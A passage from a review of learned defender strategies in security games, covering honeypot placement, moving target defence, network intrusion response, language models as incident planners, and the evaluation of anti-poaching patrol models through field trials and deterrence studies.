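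A defender who knows the attacker's type also needs to know how he chooses between equally attractive targets. Networks often contain identical copies of a server, which creates exact ties. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) compares the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, with a placement designed for a quantal response attacker, who splits his attacks evenly among tied targets. On one of the paper's networks, the equilibrium left nine targets tied, with defender payoffs between −63.1 and −91.7. The usual calculation gives the defender's payoff as −63.1, about 17 points above the average for the nine targets.

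The quantal placement did better in all 144 tests in which the defender misjudged how reliably the attacker chooses. These tests covered a single interaction, with no learning. They suggest that a defender still uncertain about the attacker should begin with the quantal placement.

A defender can study an intruder inside a network of honeypots, but the intruder may notice the deception or get from there into the real network. *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) considers a defender with 11 honeypots. The state is the intruder's location, which the defender can always see. The defender can eject the intruder, only record what he does, or interact with him a little or a lot. It is rewarded for information and penalized for interaction.

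The defender learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action in each state. After each action, the defender moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For example, if the reward is 2, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10 and the discount is 0.9, the estimate moves towards 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If the estimate was 5 and the defender moves it a tenth of the way, it becomes 5.6.

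In simulations, the average estimate approached the correct value after about 400 steps. If a typical intruder makes ten moves before leaving, reaching 400 steps takes 40 intruders who behave alike. Huang and Zhu note that intruders can leave at any time, and that one who recognizes the honeypots may act deceptively.

### Moving target defence

A defender can also use moving target defence, which means changing the system's configuration or moving its protection from one machine to another so that what the attacker has learned or gained becomes less useful. Each change can slow the system down or interrupt service, so the defender has to decide when a change is worth it.

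In *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence*, Datar and Dujardin (2025) study a single system that either the defender or the attacker controls. In each period, the attacker may probe the system, which gives him some chance of taking control. The defender may reimage it, which restores the original configuration and removes the attacker. The defender detects only some probes and never directly sees who is in control.

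Suppose a probe succeeds with probability 0.2 and the defender has just reimaged the system. One detected probe raises the probability that the attacker is in control to 0.20, a second to 0.36 and a third to 0.49. If control is worth 1 per period and reimaging costs 0.4, a defender who considers only the current period should reimage after the third probe. A defender who plans ahead may reimage sooner, because an attacker in control stays there until the next reimage.

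The belief also rises when the defender detects nothing. If the attacker probes in half of all periods, whoever is in control, and the defender misses 30 per cent of probes, a quiet period hides a probe with probability 0.23. The first quiet period raises the belief to about 0.05, and it passes 0.4 after 11. The defender should then reimage without having had a single alert. (The published formula for quiet periods uses the chance of detection where it needs the chance of a miss.)

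Datar and Dujardin prove that the defender's best policy against any fixed attacker policy is to reimage when the belief passes a threshold. The defender therefore has to learn only one number. In their method, the defender

1. starts with a guess at the threshold and reimages with a probability that rises steeply as the belief passes it;
2. simulates many games against the attacker's current policy;
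3. adjusts the threshold in the direction that increases its average payoff;
4. holds its policy fixed while the attacker adjusts his own threshold in the same way, and repeats until neither changes.

In the simulations, the defender's threshold rose with the cost of reimaging. When each probe cost the attacker 0.05 and the reimaging cost was very low, the attacker's best policy was never to start. The model gives every probe the same chance of success, although Datar and Dujardin observe that real attackers learn from each attempt.

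Cheng, Chen and colleagues use a zero-determinant strategy in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026). Such a strategy sets the probabilities of the defender's next move based on what both sides did in the last round. It enforces a linear relationship between the two sides' long-run average payoffs, whatever the attacker does.

The game with one guard shows how this is possible. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. Suppose the guard stays put after catching an attacker and, after a successful attack, tosses a coin to choose which target to guard next. The guard then moves from B to A after half of the successful attacks on A, and from A to B after half of those on B. The guard must make these two moves equally often, so the attacker has to succeed equally often at A and B. The attacker's average payoff is therefore always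 twice the defender's average loss.

In this game, the relationship does not help the defender, because the attacker can gain more only by doing more damage. He knows that the guard will stay where it last caught him, so he attacks the other target next and succeeds. As a result, he succeeds in two-thirds of all rounds, compared with half if the guard tossed a coin every time. No zero-determinant strategy for this game does better, because they all keep the guard in place after a capture.

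The approach works well when the defender can choose a relationship in which both players' payoffs rise together, because a selfish attacker then helps the defender. Cheng and colleagues give conditions under which such a strategy matches the defender's Stackelberg payoff, and prove that no zero-determinant strategy can exceed it. In their simulations of a network of connected devices, the defender lost little or nothing compared with using the Stackelberg strategy.

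Their strategy is also much faster to compute, taking time proportional to the cube of the number of targets. However, they compare it with the best Stackelberg strategy that reacts to the previous round, which is hard to compute. A defender who can protect any one target and accepts a fixed randomized allocation can find the best such allocation by solving a simple linear program for each target.

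The strategy reacts to attacks but doesn't learn what the attacker wants. To use it, the defender must know both sides' payoffs and see every attack. Suppose the guard doesn't notice half of the successful attacks on A and stays put after those attacks. The attacker can then succeed twice as often at A as at B, and the relationship the defender meant to enforce no longer holds.

### Responding to an intrusion in progress

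CAGE-2 is a public benchmark in which a defender protects 11 machines in three subnets. The intruder starts among the users' machines and tries to reach a server in the operational subnet to interrupt its service. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025), Le and Stadler describe the benchmark as a POMDP with about 10^39 states.

In each step, the defender can analyse a machine, add a decoy service, remove malware, restore the machine to a safe state or do nothing. Removing malware works only if the intruder has ordinary user access. Restoring also works against higher levels of access, but it carries a penalty of 1 and deletes any decoys on the machine.

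At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for every compromised user machine, 1 point for every compromised machine in the other subnets, and another 10 points while the operational server is interrupted. Restoring a user machine carries a penalty of 1 point, which takes ten steps to make up for if the intruder would have stayed on that machine. Restoring it can be worth much more if it stops the intruder from reaching the server.

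Le and Stadler's method, BF-PPO, combines a particle filter with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The particle filter represents the defender's belief as a collection of guesses about the whole network. In each step, the defender

1. picks one of its previous guesses at random and simulates its own last action and the intruder's response;
2. keeps the resulting state if the simulated alerts match the real ones, and discards it otherwise;
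3. repeats this until it has a full set of new guesses;
4. picks one of them at random and gives it to a neural network, which chooses the next action.

PPO trains the neural network by making actions that led to better results more likely, while limiting how much each update changes the policy. Each training run used 40,000 simulated attacks of 100 steps.

The table compares BF-PPO with CARDIFF, the top method on the benchmark's leaderboard. The B-line attacker uses prior knowledge of the network to go straight to the server, while the Meander attacker explores and tries to take over every machine it finds. Scores closer to zero are better.

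| Attacker | Steps | CARDIFF | BF-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 30 | −3.41 | −3.42 |
| B-line | 50 | −6.41 | −6.24 |
| B-line | 100 | −13.76 | −12.82 |
| Meander | 30 | −5.64 | −4.22 |
| Meander | 50 | −8.69 | −6.92 |
| Meander | 100 | −16.60 | −11.56 |

Each score is an average over 100 episodes. The differences against B-line are less than two standard errors, so they could be due to chance. Against Meander, the difference at 100 steps is almost nine standard errors. A score of −11.56 is roughly what the defender would lose if one user machine were compromised the whole time.

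These results depend on an accurate simulator. Both attackers follow fixed scripts, and Le and Stadler trained a separate policy for each. If a real intruder did something that was impossible in the simulator, no guess would match the alerts and the filter would keep searching forever. A defender can watch for this by counting the tries needed to find a match. In the formal model, alarms arise only from the intruder's activity, so the scores don't measure how well BF-PPO would work with frequent false alarms.

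The neural network receives only one guess at a time. When the defender picks a guess that has an intruder on the server, the neural network can't distinguish a case in which all the guesses have one there from a case in which only 30 per cent do. In the second case, it might be better to analyse the server before interrupting its service.

### Revising a wrong model of the attacker

Defenders can misjudge an attack from the start. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organizations responded as they would to criminals who wanted money. The attackers wanted to cause destruction, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

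Hammar and colleagues' method, Conjectural Online Learning, is for a defender whose list of possible models may not include the true one. The state is the number of compromised servers. The defender sees alerts and can either wait or recover the servers, which briefly interrupts service. In each step, it

1. updates its belief about how many servers the intruder controls;
2. gives more weight to the models that best predicted the recent alerts, including models of how far ahead the intruder plans;
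3. simulates the next few steps under these models for each possible action, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

Hammar and colleagues prove that the defender's beliefs about the models converge to the best fit, but the best fit can still be wrong. In the example with two types, suppose the real intruder is of neither type and triggers the decoy on 35 per cent of days, with no false alarms. After 100 days and 35 alerts, the defender is almost certain that the intruder is of type 2, with odds of about 700 to 1 over type 1.

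The defender can notice the mistake by comparing the number of alerts with the number its favoured model predicts. Type 2 should have produced about 20 alerts in 100 days, with a standard deviation of 4, so 35 is far too many for that model to be plausible. The defender should then add new models to its list, because more data will only increase its confidence in the wrong model.

The researchers tested the method on a copy of a network with 64 virtual servers and ten types of persistent attack. The method adapted to changes in network traffic and did better than SNORT, a widely used detection and prevention system, on several measures, including the share of attacks blocked. In simulations, it also converged faster than the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with.

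### Language models as network defenders

A language model can read logs and descriptions of a network as text, so it doesn't need a separate input format for each network. Several recent systems use language models to plan recovery from attacks. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) fine-tunes a model (trains it further on task examples) to propose actions from incident logs. A planner then chooses among the proposals, aiming for a quick recovery, and tracks progress as a list of completed stages, such as preserving evidence.

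*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) also aims for the shortest total recovery time, and *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) penalizes each action according to how long it takes. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) first chooses which component to recover and then how to recover it. It treats progress on different components as independent, so with 11 components and six stages each, the defender can describe its belief about the stages with 66 probabilities instead of one for each of about 7 × 10^19 combinations. This assumption may mislead the defender if an intruder on one component can undo the recovery of another.

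In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested language models on honeypot placement in a mobile network. Machines join and leave the network, so the defender has to find a new equilibrium after each change. They trained six open-weight models on solutions from a linear program, then tested them on 1,524 changes in networks of 8 to 25 machines. The defender had one honeypot, and each model had to give a probability for every possible placement.

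The main measure is the exploitability gap, which is how far the defender's payoff falls below the equilibrium payoff when the attacker best-responds to the defender's placement. The equilibrium payoff averages about −364. The table shows the gap over all changes and over the 560 in which the departing machine had been on one of the attacker's possible paths.

| Method | Gap, all changes | Gap, machine on an attack path | Valid answers | Seconds |
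|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 9 | 7 | 100% | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 217 | 433 | 72% | 2.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 257 | 480 | 72% | 2.1 |
| Equal probabilities | 480 | 451 | 100% | Under 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, not fine-tuned | 511 | 531 | 57% | 1.3 |
| Most central connections | 636 | 563 | 100% | Under 0.001 |

Fine-tuning reduced the gap for all six models. Five of them did better overall than choosing every placement with equal probability, which no model did without fine-tuning. But most of the improvement came from changes that left the attacker's paths intact. When the departing machine had been on a path, Mistral was the only fine-tuned model that did better than equal probabilities, and only slightly.

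Some of the success on the easier changes may come from memorization. Sayed and colleagues split the examples at random, so the training and test sets can contain the same network with different machines removed. If neither removed machine was on an attack path, the two examples may have nearly the same solution.

The linear program was also more than ten times as fast as every language model in the test. The researchers argue that language models would be faster than the linear program if there were more honeypots, because the number of possible placements grows rapidly. Their argument assumes that the model receives only a description of the network and names only the placements it would use. In the experiment, however, the model received a list of all the placements and their payoffs and had to give a probability for each, so its work would also grow rapidly.

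The four commercial models in the test were from their makers' cheaper ranges, and the researchers didn't fine-tune them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the most capable models would perform. A language model that can run code could also run the linear program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

### Attackers who adapt and attacks that go unseen

Scoring well against a scripted attacker doesn't show how a defender would do against an intruder who studies it. The table separates these two kinds of test and shows whether each method's guarantee allows for missed attacks or false alarms.

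| Method | Attacker in the test | What the researchers prove | Whether it holds with partial observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Dagher | Simulated, with fixed skills and aims | No guarantee for learning | Not modelled |
| Huang and Zhu | Moves at random with fixed probabilities | Q-learning eventually finds the best policy | No, the defender must see the intruder's location |
| Datar and Dujardin | Learns in turn with the defender | The best policy against a fixed attacker is a threshold | Yes, if the defender knows how often it misses probes |
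| Cheng and colleagues | Best-responds to the defender's strategy | The payoffs keep a fixed relationship | No, the defender must see every attack |
| Le and Stadler | Two fixed scripts | An optimal policy exists, but BF-PPO may not find it | Yes, if the simulator is accurate |
| Hammar and colleagues | Ten types of attack on the test network | Beliefs converge to the best-fitting models | Yes, but the best fit may be wrong |
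| Sayed and colleagues | Best-responds to each placement | No guarantee for the language models | Not modelled |

Datar and Dujardin's guarantee is narrower than their test. It gives the form of the best policy against an attacker whose strategy doesn't change, but it doesn't show that the two sides' strategies will converge if each keeps adjusting to the other.

Hammar and colleagues' theory does cover an intruder who revises his own model of the defender. They also assume he sees the true state of the network and everything the defender sees. This is a cautious assumption. In their game the intruder gains exactly what the defender loses, so a policy that guarantees the defender a certain result against this intruder guarantees at least as much against one who knows less.

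The regret bounds for attackers from a known list don't apply when the defender sees only alerts, because they require it to learn at least which targets were attacked. Alerts can overrepresent subnets where attacks are easier to detect, just as snare finds overrepresent ground that is easier to search. The defender can correct for this if it knows each subnet's detection rate, for example from staging harmless test attacks. But an intruder who learns what triggers the alerts can change those rates, making the correction wrong.

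Le and Stadler suggest reversing the roles in BF-PPO to train an attacker against a fixed defender. A defender could use this to search a learned policy for weaknesses that the B-line and Meander scripts never exploit.

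## Testing a learned strategy in simulation and in the field

An attacker trained in a simulator can reveal only weaknesses that exist in the simulator, so a defender also needs other tests. A sensible order starts with tests in which mistakes do no harm and puts real targets at risk only after the strategy has passed them.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation against several kinds of attacker | Whether the method works when its assumptions hold, and how badly it does when they fail | Which simulated attacker resembles the real ones |
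| Replay on past records | Whether predictions match later finds at places rangers visited | How attackers would have reacted to different patrols |
| Limited trial | How the strategy does against real attackers in a few areas or subnets | Effects too small or too slow for the size of the trial |
| Monitored use | Whether results last as attackers adapt | What would have happened otherwise, unless some areas keep the old strategy |

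### Simulated attackers and the GUARD games

Which method performs best can depend on the simulated attacker, as it did in the tests of MINION and LIZARD. A defender should therefore test a learner against at least a best-responder, a noisy attacker, one who reacts to last month's coverage, one who imitates another type, and one whose payoffs are missing from the defender's list. The worst result matters more than the average, because the defender doesn't know which attacker will come. The simulation should also include missed snares or false alarms at realistic rates.

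The payoffs need as much care as the attackers. Researchers often draw them at random, and *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) shows why this makes a game too easy. Suppose a leader has 100 actions and every payoff is a random number between 0 and 1. Whichever action the leader commits to, the follower's best response gives the leader a random payoff. The leader can therefore pick the best of 100 random draws and get an average payoff of 0.99 without randomizing. A learner could score well in such a game without solving the problem real defenders face.

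GUARD builds games from public data instead. In its wildlife games, the value of each target comes from animal tracking data, such as the 3,183 positions recorded by collars on six elephants in and around Lobéké National Park between 2002 and 2007. Its city games use maps and census data, so a building's value depends on its type and on how many people live nearby. The attacker may also prefer targets close to an escape point. The table compares two of these games with randomized versions, in the case where one resource can protect several targets.

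| Payoffs | Lobéké: defender's payoff | Lobéké: allocations mixed | Manhattan's Chinatown: defender's payoff | Chinatown: allocations mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From data | −0.207 | 9 | −0.408 | 14 |
| Random payoff table | −0.035 | 2 | −0.026 | 1.7 |
| Random target values | −0.253 | 1.7 | −0.013 | 1 |
| Random target values and schedules | −0.270 | 1.4 | −0.032 | 1 |

The randomized games need far less mixing in both Chinatown and Lobéké. Krever and colleagues also conclude that randomized games favour the defender. This is clear in Chinatown, but in Lobéké two of the three randomized games left the defender worse off.

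GUARD supplies maps, target values and programs that compute equilibria. To test a learner, a researcher still has to add the attackers and decide what the defender observes. Some of the payoffs are also doubtful. In the Lobéké game, the defender loses a fifth as much from an attack on a covered target as from one on an uncovered target, to match a reported 80 per cent rate of catching poachers. But in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, 54 of 111 sightings of poachers from 2010 to 2016 led to arrests or fines, according to *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020). The rangers recorded another 1,952 signs of poaching without seeing anyone.

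### Replaying past records

In a replay, the defender runs a new strategy on old records and works out how it would have done. This is a fair test of predictions if the program is given only records from before the date it is predicting. It is a much weaker test of patrols because, like external regret, it assumes the attacks would have been the same if the patrols had been different.

In the game with one guard, suppose the guard tossed a coin each day for 100 days to choose between A and B, and the attacker, who gains 3 at A and 1 at B, attacked A every time. The defender replays those attacks to choose a better coverage of A.

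| Coverage of A | Attacks stopped in the replay | Attacks stopped if the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.74 | 74 | 74 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 0 |

The replay is accurate up to the point where the attacker would have switched to B. Beyond that point, it ranks the allocations in reverse order, with the worst first. The switch point can't be found from the records because the old patrols never came near it.

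Replay also can't show what would have happened in places that nobody visited. If rangers went to one of 25 cells at random each day, a new strategy would choose the same cell as they did on only about 20 of 500 days. Counting the other days as having no attacks would favour whichever strategy most resembles the old patrols. Replay is more reliable when attackers can't react, as with automated scans that try every address on a network whatever the defender does.

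### Three claims about a field trial

People who say that a patrol strategy "worked" may mean that the model ranked places correctly by risk, that rangers found more signs of poaching, or that poaching fell. Researchers test the ranking by comparing places with different predicted risk under equal patrol effort. They test whether rangers find more by comparing patrols planned with and without the model. To test whether poaching falls, they need a measure of it that doesn't come from the patrols.

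| Trial | What the researchers compared | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, 2016–17 | Areas of high and low predicted risk | Ranking |
| Murchison Falls, 2017–18 | Areas of high, medium and low predicted risk | Ranking |
| Srepok, 2018–19 | Areas of high, medium and low predicted risk | Ranking |
| York-led trial in Queen Elizabeth, published in 2016 | New and old allocations of patrols | Finding more |
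| Korup, Cameroon, 2015–16 | A season of heavy patrols and two earlier seasons | Less poaching, though without a learned strategy |

### The blind trials in Uganda and Cambodia

In *Taking it for a Test Drive*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues describe a five-month trial in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area, using predictions of attacks for November 2016 to March 2017. They chose 27 areas of nine square kilometres each, all near patrol posts and none patrolled unusually heavily or lightly in the past. They classified an area as high-risk if the model predicted attacks in at least half of its cells. The rangers didn't know which areas were high-risk.

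| Predicted risk | Areas | Kilometres patrolled | Snare observations | Observations per km | Areas with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 129.5 | 15 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Low | 22 | 322.3 | 4 | 0.01 | 3 |

The paper describes the rate per kilometre as twelve times higher in the high-risk areas, but this comes from dividing the rounded rates. The unrounded figures give a ratio of about nine. The result also depends heavily on one area. Only two of the five high-risk areas had any observations, and the published mean of 3 and standard deviation of 5.2 imply that one had 12 and the other had 3. If snares were unrelated to risk, at least two of the five areas with snares would still have been in the high-risk group about 22 per cent of the time.

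*Stay Ahead of Poachers* reports later trials of the PAWS prediction model in Murchison Falls and Srepok. The researchers chose places with little past patrolling, so that the model couldn't succeed just by sending rangers where they usually found poaching. They again hid the risk groups from the rangers. Below, a "find" means a one-kilometre cell where rangers saw any sign of poaching.

| Trial | Risk | Cells patrolled | Finds | Share of cells | Km patrolled | Finds per km |
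|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 18 | 6 | 33% | 71.6 | 0.08 |
| | Medium | 21 | 5 | 24% | 31.9 | 0.16 |
| | Low | 10 | 2 | 20% | 12.6 | 0.16 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 36 | 17 | 47% | 197.4 | 0.09 |
| | Medium | 34 | 7 | 21% | 83.4 | 0.08 |
| | Low | 13 | 1 | 8% | 45.1 | 0.02 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 | 33% | 103.8 | 0.13 |
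| | Medium | 40 | 5 | 13% | 111.4 | 0.04 |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 0% | 84.1 | 0 |

The 38 attacked cells often quoted for Murchison Falls are the total for all three risk groups over five months. In both periods, the share of cells with finds rose with predicted risk, but rangers also searched the high-risk cells more. In the first period they walked about 4.0 kilometres in each high-risk cell and 1.3 in each low-risk one, and the high-risk cells had the fewest finds per kilometre. Finds per kilometre understate the risk in heavily searched cells, because a second snare in the same cell adds nothing to the count. The true difference in risk probably lies between the two measures.

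Srepok provides better evidence because rangers covered similar distances in every group, between 2.3 and 2.8 kilometres per cell. From February to March 2019 they found signs of poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and no low-risk cells. The published significance tests treat each cell as independent, but the cells came from only five blocks per group, and one poacher can set snares across several neighbouring cells. The evidence is therefore weaker than the tests suggest, although the ranking of the risk groups held in both periods.

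In August 2025, *Generative AI Against Poaching* set out plans for further blind pilots in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park. The design keeps patrol effort similar across three risk groups, which would avoid the problem at Murchison Falls. The pilots would measure snares found per kilometre and whether the riskier groups yield more finds, so they would test the ranking again and not prevention.

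### When rangers find more

Ecologists from the University of York led a trial in Queen Elizabeth that moved patrols towards places with a high predicted chance of illegal activity. Critchlow, Plumptre and Andira (2016) report in *Improving Law Enforcement Effectiveness and Efficiency in Protected Areas* that detections rose by over 250 per cent in some cases with the same ranger resources. According to Gholami and colleagues, the trial covered three areas and detections rose significantly in two of them.

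These detections included cattle encroachment as well as snares, according to *WILDLIFE CRIMEFIGHTING BREAKTHROUGH* (2016), a statement from the Wildlife Conservation Society, which took part in the trial. The university's press release, *Poaching patrol* (2016), has a headline about decreasing illegal activities, but its text describes an increase in detections. Better detection may well lead to less poaching, but the trial didn't measure that.

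The best-known result from Srepok is also hard to interpret. Rangers removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month of the trial there, compared with 200 or 300 in a usual month. Better targeting could explain the increase, but rangers who usually remove 250 snares would also remove 1,000 if they searched twice as much ground and poachers had set twice as many snares. Srepok had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, and the trial began in the dry season, when rangers can cross rivers that block them in the wet months.

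Many of the snares also came from outside the test areas. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but in only 19 cells of the test areas over two months. The snare count therefore doesn't measure how much the model helped, though the comparison between risk groups can show that its ranking was useful.

### Deterrence and displacement

Patrols can reduce poaching by removing snares or by deterring people from setting them. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that rangers remove only about 10 per cent of snares, so patrols must work mainly through deterrence to justify their cost. Deterrence is hard to detect in patrol records because rangers who search a cell less this month will find less there, whether or not last month's patrols deterred anyone.

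Xu and colleagues separate the two effects with the model

log odds of a find = attractiveness of the cell + β × current effort + γ × past effort

A negative γ suggests deterrence. In monthly data from Queen Elizabeth, γ was −0.165, so one standard deviation more effort in one month cut the odds of a find the next month by about 15 per cent. In yearly data the reduction was 26 per cent. When the researchers replaced past effort with past finds, the yearly reduction was 40 per cent, and they suggest that poachers notice missing snares more than they notice patrols.

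The exact sizes are open to doubt. The published yearly coefficients for Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls are both 2.159 for current effort and −0.306 for past effort, a surprising match for two parks 500 kilometres apart, and the tables give no margins of error. The estimate for past finds may also be biased. Suppose rangers found snares in a cell in one year out of seven, and patrols had no effect. The year after the find would still be below the cell's average of one find in seven years, and this would appear in the model as deterrence. The bias shrinks with more periods, which may partly explain why the effect looks weaker in monthly data.

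The same paper concludes that poachers move to neighbouring cells, because past finds nearby made a find more likely. But a poacher who works across several cells would produce that pattern without moving away from rangers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* has better evidence, since it uses past patrol effort and finds that poaching rises the month after patrols in neighbouring cells. But rangers may have patrolled near those cells because they expected poaching there, so this doesn't prove that patrols displace poachers.

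Park managers often use a simpler method, plotting finds per unit of patrol effort against effort. In *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2019) tested this method on simulated parks where they knew whether patrols deterred anyone, and found it unreliable. If patrols grow every year while the price of bushmeat falls, finds per kilometre will drop as effort rises, even if patrols deter no one. Plotting the change in finds per unit of effort against the previous change in effort removes such trends. In the simulations, this identified deterrence correctly, provided the researchers knew roughly how long poachers took to react.

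Dancer, Keane and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of deterrence from patrol data*, applied the improved plot to 7,082 patrols in four parks. More patrolling preceded less snaring in one park and fewer sightings of people in two. Each effect appeared at only one of the three time intervals they tried. They found three significant negative results in their 24 main tests, compared with the 0.6 or so that chance alone would produce on average. This is some evidence of deterrence, but it can't show whether poachers stopped or went elsewhere.

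Astaras, Linder and colleagues (2020), in *Boots on the ground*, used 12 sound recorders to count gunshots in Korup National Park, Cameroon, a measure that didn't depend on rangers. From November 2015 to February 2016, the park raised its patrols to 971 kilometres, from 175 and 133 in the same months of the two previous years. The recorders picked up 766 gunshots, 15 and 21 per cent more than in those years. After allowing for rain and moonlight, the researchers found no significant link between patrol effort and gunshots.

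No similar areas kept the old patrols, so nobody can say whether hunting would have risen even more without the change. Gunshots fell sharply in January and February, so hunters may have taken some weeks to react. The recorders also can't detect hunting with snares. But measured only by kilometres patrolled, the season would have looked like a great success.

### A trial that could test prevention

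To find out whether a learned strategy prevents more snaring than a fixed one, a park could combine randomized areas with a separate survey of snares. The researchers would

1. mark out zones of five by five kilometres, each with a two-kilometre buffer on every side;
2. pair zones with similar terrain, access and past finds, and toss a coin to decide which zone in each pair gets the learned strategy;
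3. give both zones the same ranger hours, team sizes and equipment, and use a robust fixed allocation in the other zone;
4. send a separate team, who don't know which zone is which, to search randomly chosen strips in the zones and buffers before the trial and every month during it;
5. hide a known number of harmless dummy snares to measure how many the survey team misses in each habitat;
6. compare whole zones rather than cells, using an outcome they chose before the trial began.

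Giving each strategy the same number of patrol hours ensures that the trial compares the strategies rather than the amount of patrolling. Testing the effect of patrolling itself would require some zones to have fewer patrols, which many parks would refuse.

The survey team has to allow for the snares that rangers remove. Suppose poachers set 100 snares in each of two zones, and rangers remove 40 in the first and 20 in the second. A perfect survey would then find 60 and 80. Animals are safer in the first zone, but the patrols there haven't deterred anyone, as adding back the removed snares shows: the total is 100 in each zone. The researchers should report both the snares remaining and the total set, because wildlife benefits from removal as well as deterrence.

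A zone covers 25 square kilometres and the buffer around it covers 56, so a small rise in snare density in the buffer can outweigh a larger fall in the zone. If snaring falls by two snares per square kilometre in the zone and rises by one in the buffer, the zone has 50 fewer snares and the buffer 56 more. If researchers measured only the zone, they would conclude that the strategy had worked. Measuring the buffer could also reveal a benefit, since Dobson and colleagues mention policing studies in which crime fell around the patrolled area too.

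Such a trial would have to be large. Snares cluster, so counts differ greatly between zones. If the average zone has 10 snares on the surveyed strips, with a standard deviation of 10, the researners need about 63 zones per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving. With their buffers, these zones would cover more than 10,000 square kilometres, about twice the area of Murchison Falls. Good counts from before the trial could cut the number to about 23 per group if they correlated at 0.8 with the later counts. Those zones would still cover most of a large park, so several parks would probably have to run the trial together. The trial should also last at least a full season, given how late the gunshots fell in Korup.

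A network team can run a similar trial more easily. It can first let the program recommend actions while analysts still make the decisions. If the recommendations are good, the team can give the program control of some randomly chosen subnets and keep the old rules on the others. A separate group can stage harmless attacks at unannounced times and count how many each strategy stops, so the measurement doesn't rely on the strategy's own alerts. Staged attacks don't show whether real intruders have moved to other subnets, so the team also needs to monitor subnets outside the trial.

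### Signs of failure and when to fall back

A strategy that passes its trial can still fail later, and ordinary patrol records may not reveal the failure. Kuiper, Dancer and colleagues observe in *Unlocking the value of ranger-based monitoring for biodiversity conservation* that parks often collect ranger data without a clear plan for using it. One useful plan is to reserve about a tenth of patrol hours for randomly chosen places. These patrols show what is happening in places the learned strategy no longer covers, and they provide a baseline for judging its choices.

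| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random patrols find as much per kilometre as the learner's patrols | The predictions are out of date or were never good | Use the fixed allocation while retraining on recent records |
| Finds fall in heavily patrolled cells and rise next to them | Attackers have moved | Give recent finds more weight and cover the neighbouring cells |
| Attackers choose targets that no known type would choose | The list of types or their payoffs are wrong | Plan for a wider range of payoffs |
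| The allocation keeps swinging between the same targets | The learner is chasing attackers who respond to it | Hold one allocation long enough to see the response |
| Attacks keep missing the day's patrols by more than chance allows | Someone is revealing the patrols | Find the leak, since new probabilities won't help |
| Finds or alerts change suddenly after a change in staff, forms or software | The records have changed, not the attacks | Stop updating the strategy until the records are comparable |

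If rangers find fewer signs of poaching, patrols may be deterring poachers, or rangers may be looking in the wrong places. Random patrols and separate surveys help to distinguish these explanations.

The defender should decide when to fall back before it starts using the learner, while nobody has a stake in the results. If it sees every attack, it can use the maximin guarantee as the limit. In the game with one guard, maximin stops half of all attacks on average. An equally good strategy would stop 16 or fewer out of 50 attacks less than 1 per cent of the time, so the defender could switch to maximin if the learner stops that few. If it makes this check on 50 new attacks every month, it will abandon a strategy as good as maximin about once in 11 years, which is an acceptable error rate for a check that can catch a bad strategy.

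If a defender has one irreplaceable target, such as a park's last few rhinos or a server that controls every account on a network, a single unexplained attack is enough reason to return to the fixed allocation, without waiting for 50. That allocation can be maximin or, if the defender still has reliable limits on the attackers' payoffs, one that plans for the worst case within those limits.

The random patrols should continue after the switch. The defender can compare the retrained learner's predictions with what those patrols find, without acting on the predictions. Once the predictions have matched the findings for a season, the defender can try the learner again in a few areas before using it in the rest.
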